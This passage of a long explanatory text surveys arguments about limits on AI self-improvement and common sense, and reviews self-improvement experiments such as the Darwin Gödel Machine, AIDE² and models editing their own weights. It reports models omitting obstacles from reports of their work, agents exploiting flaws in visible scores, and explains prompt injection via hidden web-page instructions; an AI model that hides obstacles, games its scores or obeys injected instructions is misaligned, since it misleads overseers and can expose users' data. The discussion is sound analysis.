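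The next argument came from von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines and the critical size, or "complexity barrier", they must exceed. His design has a constructor that can build any machine from a description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller that operates both. If the machine has a description of all three parts, the constructor builds a new set and the copier gives it a copy of the description. If the description also includes another part, the offspring has that part too and passes it on, so it is more complex than its parent.

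Hall observed that no factory could reproduce itself, yet every living cell can. The lack of an engineered example therefore does not show that something is impossible, and a mind might contain a similar "concept constructor". The analogy is suggestive, but von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine shows only that a machine can build something more complex than itself, not how it would find an addition worth making.

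Evolution comes closer to answering that question. It searches for useful structures and builds on those it finds, as AM did, and each new structure enlarges the space it has to search. Hall argued that what stopped AM should also have stopped evolution at single-celled life. He inferred that something about genes keeps the search manageable as organisms become more complex. McCarthy had already asked in the 1960s how small genetic changes could produce so many interesting changes in animals. Lenat and Brown's account of AM suggests a similar answer, that a description has to suit the kind of edits made to it. Evolution took billions of years, however, so it is stronger evidence against a low limit on self-improvement than for fast progress.

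Hall thought the scientific community provided the strongest argument. A single scientist has limited memory, takes in information slowly, and ages and dies. Science as a whole has none of these limits and no visible upper bound on what it can learn. It has also taken people far beyond the concepts they evolved to use, for example by replacing an innate sense of up and down with the idea of planets moving through space.

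This argument appealed to Hall because it rests on a learner that already exists, whereas the sceptics generalise from brains and programs that may be below the necessary level. It also answers the argument from inductive bias. One scientist may have the wrong bias and never recover, but a community contains many biases and can eventually find one that fits. Hall's example was Alfred Wegener, who defended continental drift against most of his field. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build many and organise them as a scientific community, so universality requires only human-level ability.

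Self-improvement requires the ability of a research scientist, though, and Hall doubted that an average mind would be enough. He suggested that a faster machine of average intelligence might just get a lot of work done. Since even a brilliant individual can get stuck, he concluded that unlimited self-improvement would need a community of research-level systems. He therefore expected any takeoff to be slower than many people imagined.

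### What has changed since 2007

One of Hall's reasons for expecting slow progress was wrong. He called automatic programming one of the most poorly developed areas of AI, and predicted that the first human-level systems would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Programming has become one of AI's strongest skills. Genewein and colleagues mention one project in which AI translated 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks, and another in which it found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted fixes for them.

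Hall also passed on the explanation that automatic programming had languished because a system may need to know almost anything about the world to understand what a program is supposed to do. Lenat had reached a similar conclusion about discovery. Language models acquired much of this knowledge by pre-training on text, so nobody had to enter it by hand. They also do not fit Hall's division between narrow systems that learn and general systems that people program, because they are general and learned most of what they can do.

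Other premises have held up better. Nobody has built a system that improves itself without limit, and fast learners still need a bias. Hall's requirement of research-level ability is also still hard to meet. People set the direction of research in leading laboratories, and models fell far short of people in Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method.

The community may be harder to create than Hall expected. Developers can already run thousands of agents at once, but his argument depends on members with different biases, and current models tend to make the same mistakes.

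### Three sceptical claims

The claim that self-improvement soon stops can mean that a limit exists, that the limit is near, or that progress becomes very slow long before any limit. People often defend one of these claims with evidence for another.

The claim that a ceiling exists is the easiest to accept, at least for a machine with finite hardware and energy. A system that receives nothing from outside is also limited in what it can learn about the world. But a ceiling far above human ability would make little difference to whether machines can overtake their makers. Physical limits still apply despite Solomonoff's result, but their existence does not mean that the ceiling is low.

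The claim that self-improvement soon stops relied mainly on the record up to 2007, and it has since lost much of its support. The programs in that record, such as AM and Eurisko, knew very little and were poor at programming, while present systems know more and program better. Their self-improvement may also soon stop, but AM and Eurisko are weak evidence that it will.

The claim that progress slows long before any ceiling is the most plausible, and it fits AM well. AM reached a point where useful ideas had become too rare among the ones it could try, though there was more mathematics to discover. If the first improvement takes one unit of work and each later one takes twice as much as the one before, the first ten take 1,023 units and the first twenty take more than a million. A laboratory that can do 1,000 units of work will therefore make only nine improvements, even though there is no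 ceiling.

Genewein and colleagues take a similar possibility seriously for modern AI. They note that self-improvement could in principle produce faster-than-exponential growth, but in finite natural systems obstacles usually slow such growth into an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows at what point growth would slow when AI automates AI research. The history of science is not enough to settle this, because each new discovery can take more work than the last even in a field with no visible limit.

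## The view that trust, judgement and common sense cannot be programmed

People who hold this view may accept that programs will keep getting better at chess, algebra and coding, but they argue that software will always lack trust, judgement and common sense because nobody can program them. If they are right, a machine could surpass its makers at every task with a clear test and still be unfit to decide what is worth doing, including which changes to itself are worth making.

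Common sense is the unstated knowledge people use to understand a situation. Someone who notices rain fetches the cushions from the garden, and nobody has to explain that rain makes things wet or that the sofa indoors is safe. Judgement is deciding what matters when no rule settles it. A head teacher may have to decide whether to expel a bully who comes from a violent home, with no school rule for how much the violence should count. Trust involves knowing whom and what to rely on, and also being reliable oneself. People use the first ability when they ignore an email from a stranger posing as their bank. A builder shows the second when he tells the owner about rot in a wall that he could have plastered over.

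The classic argument has three steps.

1. Nobody can write these abilities down as rules.
2. Software consists of rules that somebody has written.
3. So software cannot have these abilities.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

### Polanyi on tacit knowledge

The best-known support for the first premise comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Four years earlier, *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) had used the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or a completely wrong idea, and still ride well.

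Polanyi argued that a skilled person relies on many details while attending to something else. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Anyone who says "table" twenty times while concentrating on the movements of their lips and tongue will find that the word loses its meaning. Experts have trouble describing the details they use because attending to them disrupts the skill.

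Recognising a face works in the same way. The British police had a file of 550 facial features, from which a witness could put together a likeness of a suspect. If the features were divided equally among five parts of the face, they would allow about 16 billion combinations, more than enough to give everyone on Earth a different face. Yet the picture was only one clue, because witnesses could not say exactly what they had recognised. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of his suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and he recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

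Polanyi's evidence strongly supports the first premise, but some of it also suggests how a machine might overcome the problem. In one experiment he cites, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. People soon anticipated the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked to identify them. They had learned from examples something they could not state. Medical students learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but learn to recognise it at the bedside. Polanyi wrote that a pupil who succeeds in this has discovered something the teacher was unable to tell him. If a pupil can acquire tacit knowledge without rules, perhaps a program that learns from examples can too.

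### Dreyfus on rules that need further rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned the first premise into an attack on AI. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he considered a program that bets on horses. It could compare the horses' ages, jockeys and past results, perhaps better than the average gambler. But a race may also depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod, or whether its jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. The program would never finish examining every fact that might matter, and if it used a fixed list instead, it would sometimes miss the fact that decides the race. A second program to choose the relevant facts would not help, because it would also need to know what is relevant.

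In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) generalised the point with an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A rule does not specify when it applies. If recognising the right occasion takes a second rule, then that rule needs a third, and so on forever. People do manage to follow rules, so at some point they must simply see what a rule requires in their situation. AI researchers ended the regress differently, by giving the computer data that needed no interpretation, such as holes in a punched card. Dreyfus thought this far too rigid to account for ordinary conversation. In a discussion of promising authors, for example, "The idea is in the pen" makes sense, although an idea cannot physically be inside anything. A program with rules about the sizes of objects and of pens could not interpret the sentence.

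Dreyfus anticipated the objection that a machine could make a mistake, receive the correct answer and revise its rules. He answered that such a machine would always lag behind people, who understand an odd sentence the first time they hear it.

In 1965 Dreyfus also listed what he thought computers could and could not do. He expected success with simple formal problems and only limited progress in chess and Go. He thought no program could translate natural language, guess riddles or recognise distorted patterns. Machines have since far surpassed people at chess and Go, and they translate between many languages. Dreyfus allowed that a different sort of computer might succeed, and quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on a machine that would work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Neural networks fit this description fairly well, but they run on the digital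 computers that Dreyfus had ruled out.

### Papert's reply

The mathematician Seymour Papert, Dreyfus's colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was scathing about the 1965 paper. Papert (1968) argued in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm as evidence that the problem had no solution. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry. If the list is in alphabetical order, a program can look at the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the item, and repeat, which takes at most 20 comparisons for a list of a million entries.

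Papert also separated three claims that Dreyfus had treated as one: that AI has a limit in principle, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit was close to what programs could already do. Even if research had stagnated, this would not show where the limit was. Dreyfus had drawn his conclusions from very small computers without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity might do. Papert also thought that people tend to exaggerate their own abilities, for example by calling human behaviour "infinitely variable", and then compare themselves with the simplest program they can imagine. He noted that a computer had beaten Dreyfus at chess while one of Dreyfus's papers was in press.

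These criticisms are mostly fair, and the later history of chess supports them. But Papert showed only that Dreyfus had not proved his case. It was still possible that nobody could write down common sense, and people who tried ran into much the same difficulties Dreyfus had described.

### Writing down common sense

The first detailed plan came from John McCarthy, whose Advice Taker was to reason from facts stated in formal logic. In a 1959 paper, he worked through the example of someone sitting at a desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program would be given the premises that the car was at home too, that people can walk around a home and that they can drive around a county. It would deduce from these that the first step was to walk to the car.

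The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in *Discussion of the Paper*, called the idea half-baked. He asked why the person should not take a taxi or cancel the flight, and pointed out that the example left out the time of departure and the speed of the car. He thought the "decisive question" was how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the ones it needed.

McCarthy replied that he had chosen general premises on purpose. If the program had to store a separate sentence for every possible journey, a county with 1,000 places would need nearly a million sentences. He conceded that practical problems would require a more complex model. But he believed that his small example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that adding complexity would be easy once researchers had solved them.

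Lenat's Cyc project was the most thorough test of this belief. Lenat explains in *CYC* (1995) that he and Mary Shepherd began in 1984 with little hope of success. After about a hundred person-years of work, Cyc had roughly a million hand-written facts, built from 100,000 concepts. These included the facts that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Such facts rarely appear in encyclopaedias, because writers assume readers know them.

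Nearly all of these facts have exceptions. One of Cyc's rules was that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, which fails during heart surgery and in total darkness. At first Lenat's team gave each rule a number for how certain it was, but dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules and could not keep them consistent. The team switched to treating each rule as true by default within a stated context, and had Cyc compare the arguments for and against a conclusion.

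General rules saved much work, as McCarthy had expected. Cyc contained about a thousand occupations, and a single rule that different occupations seldom overlap replaced about a million rules such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". It was harder to save work on contexts. People had to build separate ones for weddings, camping trips, business meetings, supermarkets and hundreds of other situations, and it was not obvious how many would be enough.

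Cyc found some uses. An early version could flag an employee listed in a company's records as starting work before being born. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc detected a possible case of insider dealing. It combined an organisation chart, which indicated that two people had once sat next to each other, with a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. Unlike a neural network, Cyc could list every step of its reasoning.

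Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* puts the project's total after 40 years at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, with no evidence of general intelligence. That is about $7 per rule, and about 60 rules per person per working day. The project failed because Cyc never took over its own learning, not because entering rules was slow or expensive.

The failure of one project, Cyc, does not prove that nobody could write down common sense. But Cyc was a long and serious attempt by capable people, and its failure makes the first premise much more credible than Dreyfus's arguments alone had made it.

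### Common sense that nobody wrote

The argument fails at its second premise, that software consists of rules somebody has written, because nobody writes a language model's weights. Lenat was right that writers seldom mention that people's hearts are out of sight. But books contain many scenes in which a surgeon opens a chest to reach the heart, and hardly any in which someone sees a heart without the chest being opened. A model that represents the fact that hearts are hidden will predict such passages better, so training favours representing that fact even if no sentence states it.

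A neural network doesn't contain a written rule about hearts or pens. A critic might reply that it still follows rules, since each of its multiplications is a precise instruction. Dreyfus answered this kind of objection well by pointing out that a boat's motion obeys mathematical laws without the boat following rules about where to go. The arithmetic in a network is explicit in the same sense that those laws are.

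This also ends Dreyfus's regress of rules. A developer can tell a model in plain English to be brief unless the user seems confused, without defining confusion or adding rules about when the instruction applies. Training has already settled how the model will respond, just as upbringing and practice have for a person. If the response is wrong, the reason will not be a missing rule. Dreyfus's complaint that a learning machine must always fail first no longer applies either. He imagined a machine that would patch its rules after each mistake, but a network adjusts weights that affect many cases at once, so it can learn from thousands of odd sentences and then understand a new one on the first attempt.

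Pronouns provided a convenient test of common sense. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. Lenat used this pair of sentences in 1995 to show why computers needed hand-written knowledge, and asserted that statistics about which words occur together would not determine what such pronouns refer to.

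Puzzles like these are now known as Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who used a similar example in the early 1970s. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a collection of them as an alternative to Turing's conversation test. Changing one word reverses the answer, so a program gains little from noticing that police and demonstrators often appear together. In a contest in 2016, the best entry got 58% right, not far above guessing. In 2019 researchers published a much larger and harder collection, WinoGrande, after removing puzzles in which word associations gave away the answer. A language model trained on WinoGrande got about 90% on the original schemas. On WinoGrande itself, people scored 94% and the best early models less than 80%, but later models closed most of the gap within a few years.

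These scores can overstate how much a model understands. A model that truly understands 80% of the pairs and guesses at random on the rest will get 90% of the individual sentences right. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, it will score 85%. A model that has seen the published puzzles during training may do well on either measure without understanding much. Still, Lenat's claim that statistical methods could not handle such sentences at all turned out to be wrong.

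Later critics pointed to other failures. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) report that ChatGPT told them Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know whether he dies in it. The model evidently had the fact and failed to use it. An example from 2023 is poor evidence about today's models, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "jagged" abilities, which suggests that performance is still uneven.

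In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell illustrates why no test can settle the matter. She borrows a comparison from a 2021 paper by Deborah Raji and others, about a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. After many rooms, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Benchmarks are like the rooms in the museum. A model can master many of them, but Mitchell thinks that AI still cannot reliably deal with the world outside them. Her point limits what a high score can prove, but it also means that a list of failures cannot show that common sense is impossible for a machine.

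### Weizenbaum and Smith on judgement

Some objections apply whether or not people wrote the rules. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, created the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. In its best-known form, it imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords and turning the user's words into questions. If someone mentioned "everybody", it might ask, "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with such a simple program.

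Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argues that people should keep certain decisions for themselves. He contrasted deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, with choosing. Just Tech's article of the same name describes choosing as a product of judgement that can take emotions into account. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on Weizenbaum and ELIZA, quotes his view that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions but "ought not be given such tasks". He granted that some of these decisions might be correct, but thought they would rest on a basis that nobody should accept.

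In a hostile review, McCarthy took the book to claim that computers will never be intelligent enough. Weizenbaum (1976) replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* by pointing to a passage where he had said that he could see no way to set a limit to a computer's intelligence. He thought this intelligence would remain alien in some human matters, because a computer does not grow up among people as a person does. McCarthy also could not see what was wrong with computer psychotherapy if it cured the patient. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy "cures" certain disorders too, and that patients treated by a machine would learn to see themselves as objects.

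Weizenbaum's objection is compatible with machines becoming more intelligent than their makers. It depends on whether the basis of a decision matters as well as the result. Suppose a judge and a computer would give a defendant the same sentence. If the judge has misunderstood the evidence, the defendant can show this on appeal. Weizenbaum worried that when nobody is responsible for the computer's answer, there is no basis for challenging it. A system that gave accurate reasons for its answer would meet part of this concern, but only if those reasons had actually produced the answer.

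The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made the stronger claim that machines lack judgment, a form of deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". He distinguished it from reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, and counted modern AI as reckoning even though it learns. In his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a system with judgment must care about the difference between right and wrong. In his view, computers represent the world in ways that matter to people, but nothing matters to the computers themselves. Mitchell agrees, and thinks that language models are no exception because they have no self with anything at stake.

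Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, calls Smith's conception highly idealised. Pamuk argues that it may be a suitable standard for genuine intelligence, but is a less clear guide to when people should use AI than Smith suggests. This seems right, since in practice the alternative to a computer is often a tired, hurried official with a checklist, who also falls well short of Smith's standard.

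Smith's objection sets no limit on what machines can achieve if a system that cares about nothing could behave exactly like one that cares. If caring does affect behaviour, the effect should appear when nobody is likely to check the work. For example, a person who cares whether a bridge is safe will report a crack that the inspectors missed. Developers can test whether AI systems do the equivalent.

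### Trusting and being trustworthy

Lenat and Marcus write that a trustworthy AI must, among other things, think critically about whether a source can be trusted. This requirement has become more urgent now that agents read web pages, emails and other people's code. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page, such as one to forward the user's private files, and an agent that reads the page may obey it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Conventional programs can keep commands and data in separate places, but a language model receives both as text.

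An obvious remedy, forbidding the agent to follow instructions in documents, would also block tasks that users often want done, such as installing a program by following its manual. A better rule would allow instructions that serve the user's purpose, but the agent would then have to work out what that purpose is and whether the manual's author is trying to subvert it. Dreyfus's regress becomes a practical problem here. Training can teach an agent to recognise many attacks, but an attacker can keep trying. If an agent resists 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

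Another question is whether people can trust the model. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a physician who asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer. ChatGPT cited an article that did not exist, naming a real journal and real authors who had published there. In the same period, lawyers were sanctioned for citing six court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Lenat and Marcus attribute such errors to training that made the models' output plausible but not necessarily correct.

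Models can evidently become more trustworthy in one respect while becoming less so in another. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and scored about the same on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

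OpenAI also found that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This suggests that the models can often report an obstacle but do not always do so unprompted. Training could unintentionally teach them to leave obstacles out. Suppose a grader gives one point for work that looks complete, 0.4 points for work that mentions an obstacle, and nothing when it catches an omission. If it catches half of the omissions, hiding an obstacle scores 0.5 points on average, while reporting it scores 0.4. Reporting scores higher only if the grader catches more than 60% of omissions.

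### Scarce signals for judgement and trust

The original argument fails because software can learn what nobody can write down. But to learn, it needs a signal of which attempts were better, and good signals for judgement and trust are scarce.

Common sense turned out to be the easiest of the three. Almost any ordinary sentence depends on it, so the internet supplies an enormous number of examples. Medical diagnosis also involves tacit knowledge, but a biopsy or the course of the disease often shows whether the doctor was right. A company that hires one of two candidates, however, may need years to find out how good the choice was, and it never sees what the other candidate would have done. The same is true of a laboratory choosing which research idea to pursue, a decision that people still make. Developers can ask experts to rate such decisions, but a model trained on the ratings may learn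 what experts find persuasive, including their mistakes.

Trust is hard to measure for a different reason: the failures that matter most may be rare. An agent that fails seriously in 1% of its tasks still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a serious failure. To rule out a serious failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without such a failure. The trials also have to resemble real use, and someone has to notice every failure, including cases where the agent did not mention an obstacle.

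A related objection is that much human know-how doesn't belong to any one person. Making advanced chips depends on what thousands of engineers, technicians and suppliers have learned about particular machines and materials, much of it in routines that nobody has fully written down. Small details can be very important. If making a chip takes 1,000 steps, about 37% of the chips will work when each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, compared with about 90% when each succeeds 99.99% of the time. Intel has long followed a policy called Copy Exactly, under which a new factory duplicates the equipment and procedures of an existing one, including details that nobody has shown to matter.

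Machines might still learn to make chips eventually. An AI system with access to a factory's sensors and records might learn things about the process that its engineers do not know. But it could not learn them from public text, and each experiment would be slow because an advanced chip takes months to pass through a factory. Self-improving AI software needs chips to run on, but its source code contains almost nothing about how to make them.

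## What happened when programs were set to improve themselves

The first dispute is whether a program gains anything lasting from access to its own code. Eurisko had this access in the early 1980s, and most of its changes introduced bugs. Language models write much better code, and since 2025 several systems built on them have usefully improved their own code or the code that trains models. It is harder to establish whether this has made any of them better at finding further improvements.

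### The self-editing loop

Most of these systems follow the same procedure. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an overview of the field, condenses it into a few lines of code.

1. Take the best version so far.
2. Have a language model propose a change to it.
3. Run the changed version on some tasks.
4. Have an evaluator score the results.
5. Keep the change if the score went up, discard it if not, and start again.

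Self-improvement can succeed even if most proposals fail, as long as each failure uses few resources and the evaluator identifies the proposals that work. The same is true of repeated attempts at a maths problem.

The main experiments differ in what the system could edit and what its designers kept out of reach.

| System | What it edited | What stayed fixed | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | The code of a coding agent | The language model | Programming tasks with tests |
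| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Programs that engineers chose, including training code | The goal and the scoring | Automatic checks of speed and correctness |
| autoresearch (2026) | One file of training code | The agent that did the editing | Prediction error on unseen text |
| AIDE² (2026) | The code of a research agent | The language models and the agent that proposed changes | Hidden tests on AI research tasks |
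| Self-rewriting (2026) | A model's weights | The tools and the starting weights | Maths problems with known answers |
| SelfWrite (2026) | A model's weights, over several generations | The tools and the rule for accepting edits | Hidden maths problems |

### Coding agents and training code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the company Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, starts with a simple coding agent that can rewrite its own harness. It tests each new version on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects, instead of proving that its changes help, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would. It also keeps an archive of earlier versions, including some that score below the best, and can develop any of them further. This means it can build on a change that helps only once a second change is added.

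Over one run, the agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. The agent gave itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose among them. The run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. The final agent also did better than the original when the experimenters switched the language model or the programming language, so its improvements were not merely adaptations to one model.

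Such gains can be much cheaper. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post on agent design, describes an agent that spent 17 hours and about $50 of compute working on the harness of the model Kimi K3. The model then completed 79 of 89 tasks, up from 69.

Testing every candidate usually accounts for most of the cost. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview, cites a study in which testing took 75% to 94% of the total. It also describes ELITE, a system that reads the code of several candidates and combines the parts that fit together, without first running each candidate on the tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems, ELITE raised an agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took nearly nine times as long.

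Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies the loop to any program that an engineer can score automatically. It made one kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models 23% faster. A kernel is a small piece of code that performs a heavy calculation on a chip. Gemini models also write AlphaEvolve's proposals, so a model helped speed up the training of its successors.

The faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by only about 1%, or one day in a 100-day run. A 23% speedup cuts a kernel's running time by about 19%, so this kernel can have accounted for only about a twentieth of total training time. The speedup also did not make AlphaEvolve any better at proposing changes. That could happen only months later, when Google trained a new Gemini model and used it to generate the proposals.

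Karpathy's autoresearch is the simplest of these systems. An agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better. In about 700 experiments, it found about 20 changes that also worked on a larger model. Together they cut the time that nanochat, Karpathy's training package, needs to match the 2019 model GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. The experiments needed only about 58 hours of training in total, though an engineer would find it tedious to work through so many failures.

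Strictly speaking, autoresearch does not improve itself, because the agent edits another model's training code and stays the same. Its changes may also be less inventive than the idea of an automated researcher suggests. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the agent's edits behaved like a search over hyperparameters, the numerical settings of a training run, and two standard programs for this kind of search did better.

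### A research agent that rewrites research agents

AIDE², from Weco AI, applies the loop to an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a way to score it, tries improvements until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, and submits one solution. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the research agent's code and past grades and proposes a rewrite. The rewritten research agent then attempts the same tasks on the same budget.

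The grade comes from data that the research agent never sees, because agents often exploit flaws in the scores they can see. If a new version gets the highest grade so far, the outer agent edits that version next. Because the budget is fixed, a version cannot earn a better grade just by spending more.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current version on the visible score but not on the hidden one.

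Most of the changes dealt with familiar problems. The original agent always built on its best solution so far and put its entire history into every prompt. The final version switches between five styles of solution, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", and every five steps it tries another style on its best solution. It also replaces the history with a short summary. On two of the benchmarks, this made its prompts about fifty times shorter by the end of a run. The final version also has a rule to stop the agent from choosing a solution with a lucky score, but the rule changed no choices in the runs that Srikanth and colleagues checked.

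They then tried the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run.

| Benchmark | Original agent | Final agent | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

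The final agent outperformed the original on every test, including weather forecasting, which was unlike anything it had practised. It clearly beat the engineers' agent on ALE-Bench, but its lead on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench was small compared with the margin of error. The weather result comes from three runs of one task.

The gains also carried over to other models, though unevenly. On ALE-Bench with a larger budget, the cheap model Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final agent, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original one. On MLE-Bench, the final agent made almost no difference to Fable 5's performance.

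The eight days of self-improvement relied on the two years of human work that came before, so the result doesn't show that the program outdid that work on its own. The run started from a simplified version of an agent that people had designed, and the outer agent that proposed all 99 rewrites was the engineers' own.

### A model that edits its own weights

In all the experiments described so far, the weights of the model doing the work stayed the same. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, change its own. The model could read its weights, see its marked answers to practice math problems, and run itself up to 20 times. The experimenters blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out every change by reasoning. One accepted change went as follows.

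1. The model received a report on its answers to practice problems, with a limit of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer. About 80% of the answers had run out of space, but 96% of the finished ones were right. It concluded that its reasoning was sound and that it had trouble coming to an end.
2. It compared its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next, in finished and unfinished answers.
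3. The two differed most in the late layers, so it first edited layers 56 and 48 out of 64. Most tests showed that this made it worse. In one of them, it gained one correct answer and lost six.
4. It then guessed that the problem might begin earlier and turned to layer 8. It averaged the hidden states of 20 finished answers and of 20 unfinished ones, and found the direction that led from the first average to the second. It weakened what the layer wrote in that direction by 5%.
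5. It answered the same problems with and without this edit, using the same random numbers. In three tests of increasing size, the edit gained 4 correct answers and lost 2, gained 6 and lost 5, and gained 14 and lost 4.
6. The model submitted the edit. The experimenters tried it on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens, and accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

The edit in step 4 is a short formula. It replaces each of the two matrices through which the layer writes its output, W, with

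W − 0.05 uuᵀW

where u is a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction. If the layer used to add 10 units in that direction, it now adds 9.5, and its output at right angles to u does not change.

That edit gained only 42 correct answers out of 3,920. In a second series of eight sessions, Fan and colleagues added a final check on practice problems that the model could not see, and the model could then submit or withdraw its edit. It submitted three edits, which raised accuracy on the 490 problems by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, although the 0.5-point gain could easily be chance. Each session took about three hours. The best edit, which was also the crudest, added 0.5 to the same setting in 48 layers.

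Nearly all of the gain seems to come from the model finishing more of its answers. Before the best edit, 33.6% of its answers ran out of space, and afterwards 26.1% did. About 86% of the finished answers were correct in both cases, so the model probably did not become better at mathematics.

Each of the eight sessions began with the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before. Accuracy rose steadily because the three edits happened to come in order from worst to best. If the best had come first, replacing it with either of the others would have lowered the score. Fan and colleagues nevertheless emphasise that the model "only gets better" over the eight sessions, and Huxiu reports eight consecutive rounds of improvement.

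The experiment does weaken the objection that a model can do nothing useful with its own weights. In another test, the experimenters damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. The undamaged model found the matrix, which stood out because one number was 1,397 times the typical size, and capped the extreme values. This restored accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged copy. The copy would have reached 55% if the model had not also capped values in 19 healthy matrices, but the model evidently could not tell which of its repairs were doing harm.

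Smaller models from the same family did much worse with the same tools. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and the one with 4 billion withdrew edits that had ruined it. The one with 9 billion submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

None of these edited models went on to edit itself. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) used a system called SelfWrite to have a newer 27-billion-weight model do so. In each generation, the current model wrote eight candidate edits. If the best edit raised the model's score on 500 hidden problems, the system built it into the weights, and the changed model wrote the next eight. Over five generations, the gains were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points.

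On another 500 problems not used to choose edits, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. The total gain on the hidden problems used to choose edits was larger, at 2.5 points, as we would expect when a system picks the best of several noisy scores. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of half a point, the best of eight useless edits will appear to gain about 0.7 points on average.

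### How often agents change the way models learn

Better harnesses and settings can improve a system only to a limited extent. Chi and colleagues argue that if self-improvement is to compound, most of the compounding has to come from better training algorithms, because every later model benefits from them. Their benchmark, AI4AI-Bench, tests whether agents can design such algorithms.

In each of ten research projects, an agent receives a different type of working algorithm and has four hours on one advanced chip to improve it. The experimenters then run the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with a test that the agent could not use. The original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.

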